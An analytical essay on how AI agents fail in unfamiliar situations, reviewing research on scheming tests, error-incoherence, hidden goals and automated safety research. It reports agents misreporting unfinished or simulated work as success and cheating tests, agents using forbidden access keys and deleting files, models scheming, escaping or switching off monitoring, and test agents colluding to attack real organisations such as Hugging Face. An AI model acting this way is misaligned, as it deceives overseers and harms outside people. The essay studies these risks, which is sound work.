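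A standard safety test is an unfamiliar situation for a model like this. The model passes because its misconduct doesn't carry over to the test, but the misconduct returns in work that resembles its training. A developer who didn't know about the bad data would have little reason to test the model on such work. The Anthropic researchers found something similar in a model after further training with human feedback, so the pattern isn't limited to artificial training setups.

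Tests of scheming have a related problem, which is that a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, compared how often models acted covertly before and after being trained not to. They used environments that were not part of the training, which is the right way to test whether good conduct carries over. But a fall in covert actions is good evidence of safe conduct elsewhere only if the model would have behaved the same way without recognising the test.

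### Is the difficulty in safety itself?

The results from imitation and from Shen's penalty can both be right. Shen's agents read the rules before each task, while the customer-records learner apparently had to infer them. Shen's agents also lost reward whenever they broke a rule, but a learner that only copies a careful teacher never finds out which departures from the teacher's behavior are serious. Shen also counted broken rules, which is a closer measure of harm than how far a learner's behavior differs from its teacher's.

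Safety itself does seem to add some difficulty. A safe agent has to get the task right and also adapt its precautions to the details, and the control theorem shows that this can make the right behaviour much less predictable from one task to the next. Shen's agents still broke many rules when several requirements changed at once, even after training designed to prevent this.

But the case for blaming unsuitable training is stronger. The theorem applies to a simple kind of system and assumes the learner has no other information about the rules, such as written instructions. A small model trained with stated rules and a plain penalty became considerably safer on tasks it had never practised, and its performance didn't suffer. Bad conduct learned from narrow training also spreads to other situations, which counts against the idea that only skills generalise widely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits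 a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the misconduct broader. More varied training might broaden good conduct too, though that experiment didn't test it.

Suitable training may be hard to provide outside an experiment. Shen built tasks in which software recorded every violation, so all were penalised. In real work, developers can penalise only the violations they detect, so penalising agents might teach them the subtler misbehaviour that Ngo and colleagues warn about.

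A fairly simple experiment would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could repeat the customer-records study with the rules in the learner's prompt and a penalty for breaking them, then train on more and more kinds of task. If the gap between safe and unsafe learners on new tasks closed, the original problem was mostly a lack of suitable training. If the gap remained however varied the training became, safety itself would be the more likely cause.

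## Whether failures are random or consistent

An agent that breaks a rule in one run may follow it in the next. Pursuing a wrong goal for days or weeks takes consistent behaviour, because an agent that drifts between aims will undo its own work. Random errors look more like accidents, so evidence that models fail at random would be reassuring about their goals. But it would weaken the argument that they are too incompetent to do harm, because retries can overcome random errors but not consistent gaps in skill.

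### A survey about hot messes

The idea that smarter systems might fail more randomly comes from machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), he proposed that behaviour tends to become less coherent as intelligence increases. He pointed out that people who fear an AI relentlessly pursuing a wrong goal assume the opposite. As a counterexample, he noted that humans seem to be the smartest animals, yet they constantly work against themselves.

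He tested this with 14 researchers he knew, most of whom had worked on both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed set of goals explains what the entity does. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

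The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. He acknowledged that clever entities might look incoherent only because people can't follow their plans. An entity could also become more effective while becoming less coherent. He treats effectiveness as roughly the entity's total ability multiplied by the fraction of it that serves its aims. If ability triples from 1 to 3 while that fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.5, effectiveness still rises from 0.8 to 1.5.

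*Notes on the Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment*, a reply on LessWrong, calls the survey weak evidence against catastrophe and suggests asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings. That seems a better way to judge danger, since a large company can have many employees working against each other and still have far more influence than an ant pursuing a single goal.

### Splitting the error in two

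Sohl-Dickstein then worked with a team that measured models directly, in research for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran each model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, with both parts added up over all the questions:

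error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its average answer is right and all of its error comes from random variation between attempts.

For a multiple-choice question, let y be a list with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for each of the others. Let f be the model's answer in one run, written the same way, and f̄ the average of f over all runs. With squared error, the split is

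E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²

where E means the average over runs. The main results use a logarithmic version of this, and Hägele and colleagues report that the different versions gave similar trends.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, with at least 30 runs per question. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge). The models also repaired real software in SWE-bench and answered safety questions, including some about being disconnected.

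SWE-bench uses small automatic checks called unit tests to determine whether a repair works. Suppose a task has two tests, and the agent's code always fails one and passes the other in half of the runs. The error is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, bias² is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 and the variance is 0.125, so error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is about 0.17. Most of the error is bias, although the agent may simply not know how to make the first test pass. Bias therefore includes consistent capability failures as well as consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

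### Longer runs have more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, then calculated error-incoherence for the short, medium and long groups. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length across the models and kinds of task, and with the number of actions in SWE-bench. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. The evidence from the multiple-choice safety questions is less complete because the paper leaves out question sets that showed no noticeable trend.

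A model can make more mistakes without its mistakes becoming more scattered. If it gave the same wrong answer to a hard question every time, its error-incoherence would be 0. So the greater number of mistakes on harder tasks doesn't by itself explain the result, though a commenter on LessWrong thought it made the result obvious.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs for each question at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, although the model was right about equally often in both halves. The same was true of SWE-bench runs with more actions.

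A critic on LessWrong offered another explanation for that result. Short, plausible arguments may exist for only one or two of the possible answers, while long ones exist for almost any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers raised the models' reasoning budget, a setting for how much a model may think before it answers. Error-incoherence on GPQA fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so making a model think longer doesn't seem to make its errors less consistent. Instead, the model's uncertainty may cause both the longer reasoning and the inconsistent errors. The correlation between the two is still useful for predicting how an agent will fail on a long job, but it is weaker evidence that the length of the job will make the agent erratic.

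### Model size gives mixed results

The results for model size are much less clear. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, their errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Results for Gemma 3 and Llama 3 were broadly similar, except that Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

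The paper's abstract stresses that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. RobertM, a LessWrong writer, calls this a selective reading in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), because coherence stayed the same or increased as models got larger in most of the experiments on size. With Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group.

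Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments. In two of the three settings he counted, errors became more incoherent as intelligence increased, while results for the third, language models, were mixed. But one of those two is his own survey, and the other is an artificial task with very small networks. The language models seem by far the best guide to how larger ones will behave, and they show no reliable trend in either direction.

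The artificial task is worth describing because it tries to test whether a system learns the right goal before it learns to pursue it well. Hägele and colleagues trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where x is the current position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets the shape of the valley around it. The valley curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes the descent awkward. After training, each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, using its own predictions throughout.

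Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the correct objective before they learned to take good steps consistently over a long sequence. If large models learned the same way, that would count against Soares's view that skill generalizes further than goals do.

But RobertM points out that bias caused by a lack of ability is different from bias caused by pursuing a different goal. Every network in this experiment learned from an optimizer that was moving toward the correct target, and nothing in the training favoured another one, so a small network that missed the target showed a lack of ability rather than a different goal. The networks also made their most probable prediction every time, so the variance came from the different starting points and not from repeated attempts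 at the same problem.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each output affects what it does next, and only a tiny fraction of such systems optimize for a fixed goal. RobertM replied in a post that only a tiny fraction produce grammatical English either, yet developers have trained models to do that. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this and said it was his point, since every useful property takes work to instil. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect developers to find coherent pursuit of a goal harder to instil than the right goal.

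RobertM notes that AI companies put great effort into making systems solve hard problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this effort reduces the total error but doesn't particularly push the remaining error toward either bias or variance. Both could be right, since a company might cut an agent's errors to a hundredth of their present level and the remaining errors could still be random.

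### Rare misconduct can look like noise

Misalignment risk depends partly on whether a model's few bad actions have anything in common. Error-incoherence is a poor measure of this when the bad actions are rare. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

Suppose a question has three possible answers and a model gives the right one in 99% of runs. In the other 1%, it always gives the same wrong answer. Its average answer is (0.99, 0.01, 0), compared with a correct answer of (1, 0, 0), so

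bias² = 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002.

Each wrong run has a squared error of 1² + 1² = 2, which makes the average error 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The variance is the remaining 0.0198, and error-incoherence is 0.0198/0.02 = 0.99.

Now suppose the wrong runs split evenly between the two wrong answers. The average answer becomes (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), bias² falls to 0.00015, and error-incoherence is 0.9925. Error-incoherence hardly changes, although the first model gives the same wrong answer every time it fails and the second gives each wrong answer equally often.

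| Share of runs that are wrong | Error-incoherence if the wrong answer is always the same | Error-incoherence if two wrong answers are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.9925 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.925 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.25 |

For a single question, the measure mostly tracks how often the model is wrong. It is better at distinguishing between models that both fail 10% of the time across 100 questions. A model that always fails the same 10 questions scores 0, while one that fails each question in a random 10% of runs scores at least 0.90.

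A tester looking for rare but consistent misconduct could leave out the good runs and measure how often two bad runs match. In the example with three answers, that gives 100% for the first model and 50% for the second. This test would need far more than 30 runs, though, because a model that misbehaves 1% of the time has a 74% chance of having no bad runs in 30.

RobertM makes a similar objection with a model that has tiny variance and a bias a thousand times smaller. By the paper's measure, its errors are almost entirely incoherent, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it won't coherently pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model would still be much safer than one whose errors are mostly bias. If its unintended goals varied between copies and over time, it would be less able to pursue any of them. He makes an exception for a model whose training rewarded the wrong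 goal.

His answer seems right about a model whose goals vary, but when errors are rare, a high score doesn't establish that its goals vary. RobertM also complained that the paper leaves no room for scheming. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would show up as bias because it consistently brings about an outcome nobody intended. That holds for a schemer that misbehaves in most runs, but one that behaves well in 99 runs out of 100 would show up almost entirely as variance.

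A third possibility is that a model misbehaves only in certain situations, like the models that gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled their bad training data. Repeated runs in one of those situations could reveal bias, but only if the tester thought to include that situation.

A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that in many games the best strategy is to choose randomly between moves, as a good poker player does when bluffing. Such a player acts differently from game to game, so a measure that compares single moves could wrongly count skilled play as incoherence.

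### What the researchers changed

One of the "Hot Mess" researchers said in a reply to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. The researcher said a more exact name for what they had measured would be "cross-sample error-consistency", meaning whether a model makes the same errors when it repeats a task. The researcher distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single run are related.

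Consistency within a run matters a lot for carrying out a harmful plan. Suppose an agent does a job ten times and each time skilfully pursues a different wrong goal until the end. Its errors would vary greatly between runs, yet every run could do damage. Copies of the agent would have trouble working together because their goals would differ, but a single copy might be able to do harm without help.

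Sohl-Dickstein agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. He apologised for the blog post that accompanied the paper, which he said the team had put together much more hastily than the paper. The revised versions use "error-incoherence" in many places. The blog post now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and calls the results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents. *From Drift to Hot Mess Failures*, a later LessWrong post, welcomes the narrower term and attributes much of the dispute to the several meanings of "coherence".

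These changes deal with most of the criticism about wording. They leave open why errors scatter. Another LessWrong writer suggests that the total mixes three kinds of failure, each of which a researcher could test for:

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model reads a warning or an instruction early on and has lost track of it by the time it acts. | Repeat the information just before the decision. |
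| The model never looks for a danger that it could have found with one question or one check. | Prompt it to gather more information before it acts. |
| The model has all the relevant information and still makes a harmful choice. | See which failures remain after both of the other tests. |

The writer expects that lost information causes most of the scatter in long runs and that agents rarely make harmful choices when they have full information, but offers no results. The tests would be valuable because only the last row clearly involves a wrong goal. An agent that forgets its instructions has a skill problem that a longer memory or a timely reminder might fix.

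Hägele and colleagues expect one source of consistent failure to remain. They split bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. Better training may close the first gap but won't close the second. They believe the objectives in their own tasks had no serious flaw, but they worry that with a badly chosen objective the second gap would come to dominate the error. Shen's experiments fit this worry, because the agents learned to break rules consistently when the reward favoured it.

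### Hard tasks are not always unfamiliar ones

Most of the paper's tasks are standard benchmarks, and the experiments compare longer or harder tasks with shorter or easier ones. That is different from comparing unfamiliar situations with familiar ones. A hard task, such as a long sum, can be familiar, and an unfamiliar request, such as one for a video call during a pandemic, can be easy.

A question can be harder or easier for a model than it is for people. On GPQA, human difficulty labels were a poor guide to how long models reasoned, but different models tended to spend longer on the same questions.

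The researchers varied the situation a little on GPQA and MMLU by running each question with ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt, three times each, so the variance includes some sensitivity to context. The artificial task also involves a kind of novelty, because a network's mistakes can carry it away from the paths it saw in training. Small networks followed the correct path for a while and then stagnated. But these experiments don't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar situation on a capable model.

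The CoinRun experiment did isolate such an effect, and the agent's failures were consistent. One agent in one game can't establish a general rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that errors in unfamiliar situations will be random because errors on hard questions are.

A direct test would pair tasks that are equally hard for a model, one close to its training and one far from it, and compare how much the model's errors vary across runs of each. More varied errors on the unfamiliar tasks would support the view that novelty makes agents flounder. If the model kept reaching the same wrong outcome on those tasks, that would look more like goal misgeneralization, although researchers would still have to rule out a consistent lack of skill.

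### Averaging the errors away

If errors are random, a system can reduce them by sampling several answers and combining them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. In theory, averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias alone:

error = bias² + variance / E

The results followed this closely. As a made-up example, suppose bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3. A single answer has an error of 0.4, and three-quarters of that comes from variance. Averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.03 and the error to 0.13, so less than a quarter of the remaining error comes from variance.

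An agent could do something similar before each step of a plan by drafting the step several times and choosing the most common version. If each draft is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, at least three out of five drafts will be right 99.1% of the time. That would raise the chance of completing the 32-step plan described earlier from about 3% to 76%. Unlike a retry after a failed action, a discarded draft may also leave nothing in the outside world for people to notice.

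Taking a majority vote among repeated samples strengthens whatever a model already tends to do. If Alice's assistant chooses a restaurant in 60% of its drafts and a video call in 40%, a majority vote among 25 independent drafts will choose the restaurant about 85% of the time. If a model proposes a harmful action in 1% of its drafts, the chance that most of five independent drafts propose it is about 1 in 100,000. Developers could use this to filter out rare misconduct if they compare the drafts before the agent acts on any of them.

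Hägele and colleagues call averaging impractical for agents in many real settings, because nobody can return the world to its earlier state for another attempt. An agent that has sent a threatening email can't go back and sample again. The email may change what people do next, and the agent has to continue from there. Small errors can build up this way unless something corrects them.

Drafting still helps with an action that can't be undone if the error is in the agent's choice and most of its drafts don't repeat it. It doesn't help if every draft relies on the same false belief about how people or machinery will respond. The agent would have to test that belief, and the test itself might be visible or irreversible. Random error is therefore likely to be a weak barrier in software work, where an agent can often rehearse on a copy and reset it, and a stronger one in work with people or physical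 equipment.

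## How failure under novelty can add to risk

An error that ruins a harmful plan can still do damage. Failure in unfamiliar situations can also add to risk indirectly, by hiding a wrong goal from testers or by introducing errors into the research people rely on to make the next system safe.

### Accidents

The harm a mistake does depends largely on what the agent has permission to do. A confused assistant that can only suggest bookings wastes a minute of Alice's time, but one that can also spend her money and delete her files could lose her either. Agents work fast, so one may repeat a mistake many times before anyone checks. Copies of the same model also tend to fail in the same way, so a single unusual event could make thousands of them fail at once.

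The real cases people cite are mostly small. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) mentions an internal agent at Meta that posted inaccurate advice without approval. An employee followed the advice, and for a while staff could see data they weren't authorized to view.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk when there is no adversary, as it does with human mistakes. An adversary can hide problems from testers and look for the weakest point in a defence. Their argument seems right, although testing helps least in situations nobody thought to test. Backups and limits on permissions are more useful there, because they work even if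 nobody foresaw the mistake.

Some writers leave accidents out of misalignment risk because an agent that causes one isn't pursuing an unintended goal. Accidents also have a different remedy, since greater skill prevents them but doesn't correct a wrong goal. Counting accidents as misalignment risk can therefore change the conclusion about whether greater skill makes a system safer overall.

In the earlier example of 100 unfamiliar situations with independent failures, Alice's assistant competently pursued a wrong goal in 16 situations and failed only through lack of skill in 36. Suppose a quarter of those 36 end in an accident. The 9 accidents and the 16 situations with a wrong goal make 25 harmful situations. If the assistant's skill became perfect while its goals stayed the same, the accidents would stop, but it would competently pursue a wrong goal in 40 situations, so the total would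 rise from 25 to 40. If three-quarters of the 36 ended in accidents instead, the total would be 43, and perfect skill would reduce it to 40.

These totals unrealistically give equal weight to every harmful situation, when one competent attempt to seize power would matter more than many botched bookings. But if accidents count as harm, a brittle agent isn't safe just because it would also fail to take over.

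### Strong skills and weak judgement

An agent may be excellent at technical work but poor at judging whether an act is permitted or whether the system it is working on is real or simulated. Its average ability is then a weak indicator of how dangerous it is.

Suppose two agents both average 60% across technical work and judgement. The first completes 60% of its technical tasks and recognises 60% of forbidden shortcuts, while the second completes 95% of its tasks but recognises only 25% of forbidden shortcuts. If every task offers a forbidden shortcut, and an agent takes it whenever it doesn't recognise it as forbidden, the first agent takes the shortcut and completes the task in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of cases, and the second in 0.95 × 0.75 = 71%.

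Shen's agents showed a milder version of this when they did all the real work but still broke rules. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes agents on difficult tasks using access keys they shouldn't, deleting files and crossing security boundaries. Greenblatt saw only a little of this himself and relies mainly on reports from others, including Anthropic, which calls it "overeagerness".

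He also describes agents that had to build a complete computer attack. Simulating one part while working on another is sensible, but the agents sometimes presented mostly simulated results as full successes. It is hard to tell whether such an agent has lost track of what is real or is just making its work look good. The opposite mistake, taking a real network for a practice one, would be more dangerous because the agent could attack it with all its skill.

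The inability argument applies to these agents only if they lack a skill that the harm requires. Judging what is permitted isn't such a skill, because an agent needs it only to avoid the harm.

The best reply is that judgement is also a skill, and developers have commercial reasons to improve it. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people will be reluctant to use systems they can't trust. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problems he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. His estimates cover overselling and cheating as well as overeagerness, on tasks about as hard for future models as his tasks were for the models he used.

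This reply is convincing when the customer notices the overreach and is harmed by it, but weaker when the harm falls on somebody else or when breaking a rule gets the job done. Developers can also enforce limits in software instead of relying on an agent's judgement, but an agent that is very good at computer security might get past a limit that would stop a weaker one.

### Goals that stay hidden until skill improves

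A model too weak to act on a wrong goal may behave just like a model with the right one. The tree-chopping agent described earlier is a small example. Someone who tested it only while it was clumsy would have had no reason to worry about the forest.

Greenblatt has invented place names for situations a developer might face. In "Easyland", the developer finds no problems and can rule out scheming in the current models. In "Lurkville", the models are scheming but avoiding detection. In "Slopolis", they aren't scheming, but on tasks that are hard to check they produce poor work that looks good. A developer whose models do well on easily checked tasks and show no serious misalignment in tests could be in any of these places.

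Many flawed models may have no hidden goal. Grace imagines a system built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that together keep a house tidy. It would reliably tidy the house it was built for, but she wouldn't expect it to find strange new ways of tidying or to pursue tidiness reliably in unfamiliar circumstances. Nothing would push it to become more consistent unless its reflexes happened to include changing itself. More skill would make it better at cleaning without revealing a hidden goal. The worry about hidden goals therefore applies only to models with a goal that stays fairly stable as their skill grows.

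titotal's argument about warning shots points the other way, since people can learn from a model that acts on a wrong goal too early. Whether they get the chance depends on how quickly skill grows. Suppose models start making attempts when their skill reaches 50 on some scale, and succeed at 80. If each generation gains 10 points, models at 50, 60 and 70 will try and fail, which gives people three warnings. If a model at 45 is followed by one at 85, there will be no warning at all.

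A model that can judge its own chances might also wait until it reaches 80. That could remove the warnings even if its skill grew slowly, unless the prospect of a stronger rival made waiting too risky.

Warnings also have to lead to a real fix. In "Schemeria", another of Greenblatt's scenarios, a developer repeatedly catches models trying to escape from the data centre. Training against these attempts only stops the models from taking those particular opportunities. Companies may also make the problem harder to see. Greenblatt points out that they keep the training methods that produce models that behave well in ordinary use. This favours models that exploit flaws in their training but look good elsewhere, and a scheming model could do both.

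Early warning of a misaligned goal works if models act on the goal before they can succeed, people notice, and the fix changes the goal as well as the visible behaviour. The goal stays hidden if a model lacks the skill to try or knows enough to wait. For now, people seem fairly well placed to notice. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. They warn that techniques tested on such models may not work on models that surpass humans.

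Testers could look for a hidden goal by giving a model the skill it lacks. For example, they could tell the model, inside a sealed test, how to switch off its monitoring, then see whether it does. They would have an early warning if it switched the monitoring off without a good reason, and some reassurance if it left the monitoring on, as long as it hadn't recognised the test.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

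Kendiukhov doubts that people would respond well even to clear warnings. Most well-known stories of AI takeover involve an extremely capable system, and Kendiukhov thinks this is partly because their writers assume people will defend themselves fairly well. If institutions handle new technology badly, a system only slightly better than humans in the relevant fields might cause a catastrophe.

In one of Kendiukhov's examples, AIs and human sympathisers slowly develop a dangerous virus. They document some of the work in public, but the people who care can't stop it, and those who could are busy or unconvinced. In other examples, a government orders a company to turn off its safety filters, or companies reject a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2%.

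Kendiukhov cites several real blunders as evidence. At OpenAI, a coding error reversed a model's reward signal. The people rating its answers had been told to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Kendiukhov also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says he wrote a memo warning OpenAI about its poor security, that HR told him his concerns were unconstructive, and that OpenAI later fired him.

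In one of several objections in the comments, a reader argued that human extinction is much less likely without superintelligence or an AI that rapidly improves itself. AI research depends on chip factories and many other things that a smaller disaster could disrupt, so AI development might stop while plenty of people were still alive. The commenter imagines an internet so full of scams and faulty code that people go back to paper and hardly anyone builds large AI systems any more.

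Another commenter hoped that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations much more careful. A third pointed out that *AI 2027*, one of the takeover stories Kendiukhov mentions, doesn't assume a competent US government, according to its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. Kendiukhov agreed that many scenarios assume some incompetence, "just not enough of it".

The blunders are weak evidence for a catastrophe. Kendiukhov picked them because they sound foolish, and carelessness before a small accident doesn't show that people would stay passive after many deaths. Kendiukhov also accepts that a full takeover might require a system far more capable than humans. But Kendiukhov's case weakens the warning argument, which works only if people act on the warnings they receive. The case would be more convincing if companies repeatedly saw the same serious failure and kept giving agents the same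 permissions.

### Safety research that looks sound

Companies hope to use AI to work out how to align more capable AI. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) argues that disaster would typically come from poor research by AI, which he calls "slop", rather than from scheming. In his scenario, an early system produces a solution that looks fine, but researchers can't safely test it on a superintelligent system. The company believes the problem is solved and builds the superintelligent system. Asking the early system to find flaws in its own proposal might not help, because it could find arguments that sound good to the researchers more easily than it could find a real solution.

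Wentworth offers a story here, not a measurement. Eight months later, he acknowledged that he hadn't argued strongly that scheming by early systems is unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems. The story is still plausible without that comparison, because research can be misleading even if no human or AI intends it to be.

Bowkis and colleagues explain how this could happen. Some research tasks have no clear standard of success, and people judge them in systematically flawed ways. One example is deciding what an honesty test of today's model implies about a much stronger one. If developers train agents on human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a human wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the target model that it is being tested.

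People can also make errors when they combine good studies. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming but share an assumption about how models work. As a made-up example, suppose a developer starts with a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each favourable result is twice as likely if it isn't. Ten independent results reduce the chance to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that a scheming model would then be as likely as a safe one to pass all ten studies. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%, even though the arithmetic in each study is correct.

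Greenblatt's post gives first-hand evidence that agents already make poor work look good. It is based mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models. The models often left parts of large, hard-to-check tasks undone but reported success. In one case, he asked a model to merge several approaches, one of which was blatantly cheating. The model didn't clearly flag the cheating in its summary, but did so immediately when he asked. Separate AI reviewers helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled them too. Greenblatt acknowledges that his tasks were harder than most people's and unlike the typical uses of these models. His observations are therefore a good guide to unfamiliar work but not to everyday use.

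Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures that developers published for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Such cheating is usually easy to catch because the tester knows the task can't be done, but in safety research nobody may know whether a solution exists.

An AI that does poor safety research could still help build a dangerous successor, because mistakes in capability research are easier to catch. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can train a model, measure its abilities and try again, so those mistakes soon show up. Researchers can't safely release a possibly dangerous system to find out whether it is aligned. Greenblatt thinks the present problems probably set safety work back only modestly more than capability work, but he expects the gap to widen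 as companies fix the faults that cost them money.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of reducing ten known failures in small open models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing them. For each safety benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

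share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across several benchmarks. A method that scored 0.8 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third would get 0 overall, so agents couldn't succeed while ignoring one kind of test. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

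Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers on seven of the failures, and the agents' best methods did better than those ideas on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents because they could keep revising their methods, while the people could not, and because each winning method was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which they found cheating. In some of those runs, agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, which might get a higher score by luck.

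This is good evidence that AI can already do useful safety research when people have a reliable way to measure success. It is much weaker evidence about the problems raised by Wentworth and by Bowkis and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure. Results from training against a single benchmark didn't generalise, which suggests that the choice of tests matters a great deal. If agents eventually choose the tests as well, a flaw in a test could affect all the research that relies on it.

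AI systems that people trust to do research may not need to be perfect. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, suggests that the first such systems could improve the alignment and judgement of their successors. They think that, given a good start, these systems would probably manage the risks even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. But they warn that a bad start could lead directly to catastrophe.

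Under one plan, developers would hand over work to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, since weaker systems are less likely to scheme and are easier to oversee. Persistent weakness at unfamiliar conceptual work makes this plan harder. If a model is very good at coding but poor at judging research, developers may have to train a much more capable one before its judgement is good enough. By then, it may also be better at scheming. A developer could avoid this by improving judgement directly, or by waiting, if competition leaves enough time.

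The effect of continued failure on each source of risk depends on what keeps failing and on what people do in the meantime.

| Route to harm | Does persistent failure raise or lower the risk? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Raises it. | As long as agents make serious mistakes in new situations and have permission to do damage unchecked. |
| Strong technical skill with weak judgement | Raises it if only judgement keeps failing. Lowers deliberate or skilful harm if technical skill fails too. | Until judgement catches up, or until limits that the agent can't get past make its judgement less important. |
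| Hidden goals | Lowers the immediate risk. Raises later risk if people mistake weakness for good goals, but lowers it if failed attempts lead to real fixes. | The protection lasts until the model can succeed. Warnings may stop sooner if it learns to wait. |
| Poor safety research | Raises it once people rely on the AI's judgement. | Until people can check the hardest work or AI can do it reliably. The harm may last longer if they have already deployed a stronger system on false assurance. |

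## Incidents in which agents exceeded their permissions

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had targeted real organisations or people during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Each situation was unfamiliar in some way, and the agents kept most of their technical skill.

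An agent that attacks a real company during such an exercise might believe the company is part of the exercise. That would be a capability failure, and the agent would probably stop once it learned otherwise. If the agent knows the attack is off-limits, the explanation might be reward hacking or goal misgeneralization. These can produce the same behavior, and telling them apart usually requires knowing what training rewarded.

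### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI measures its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to use one specified security flaw to get the flag. In July 2026 it launched tens of thousands of agents on these exercises, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these counts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models.

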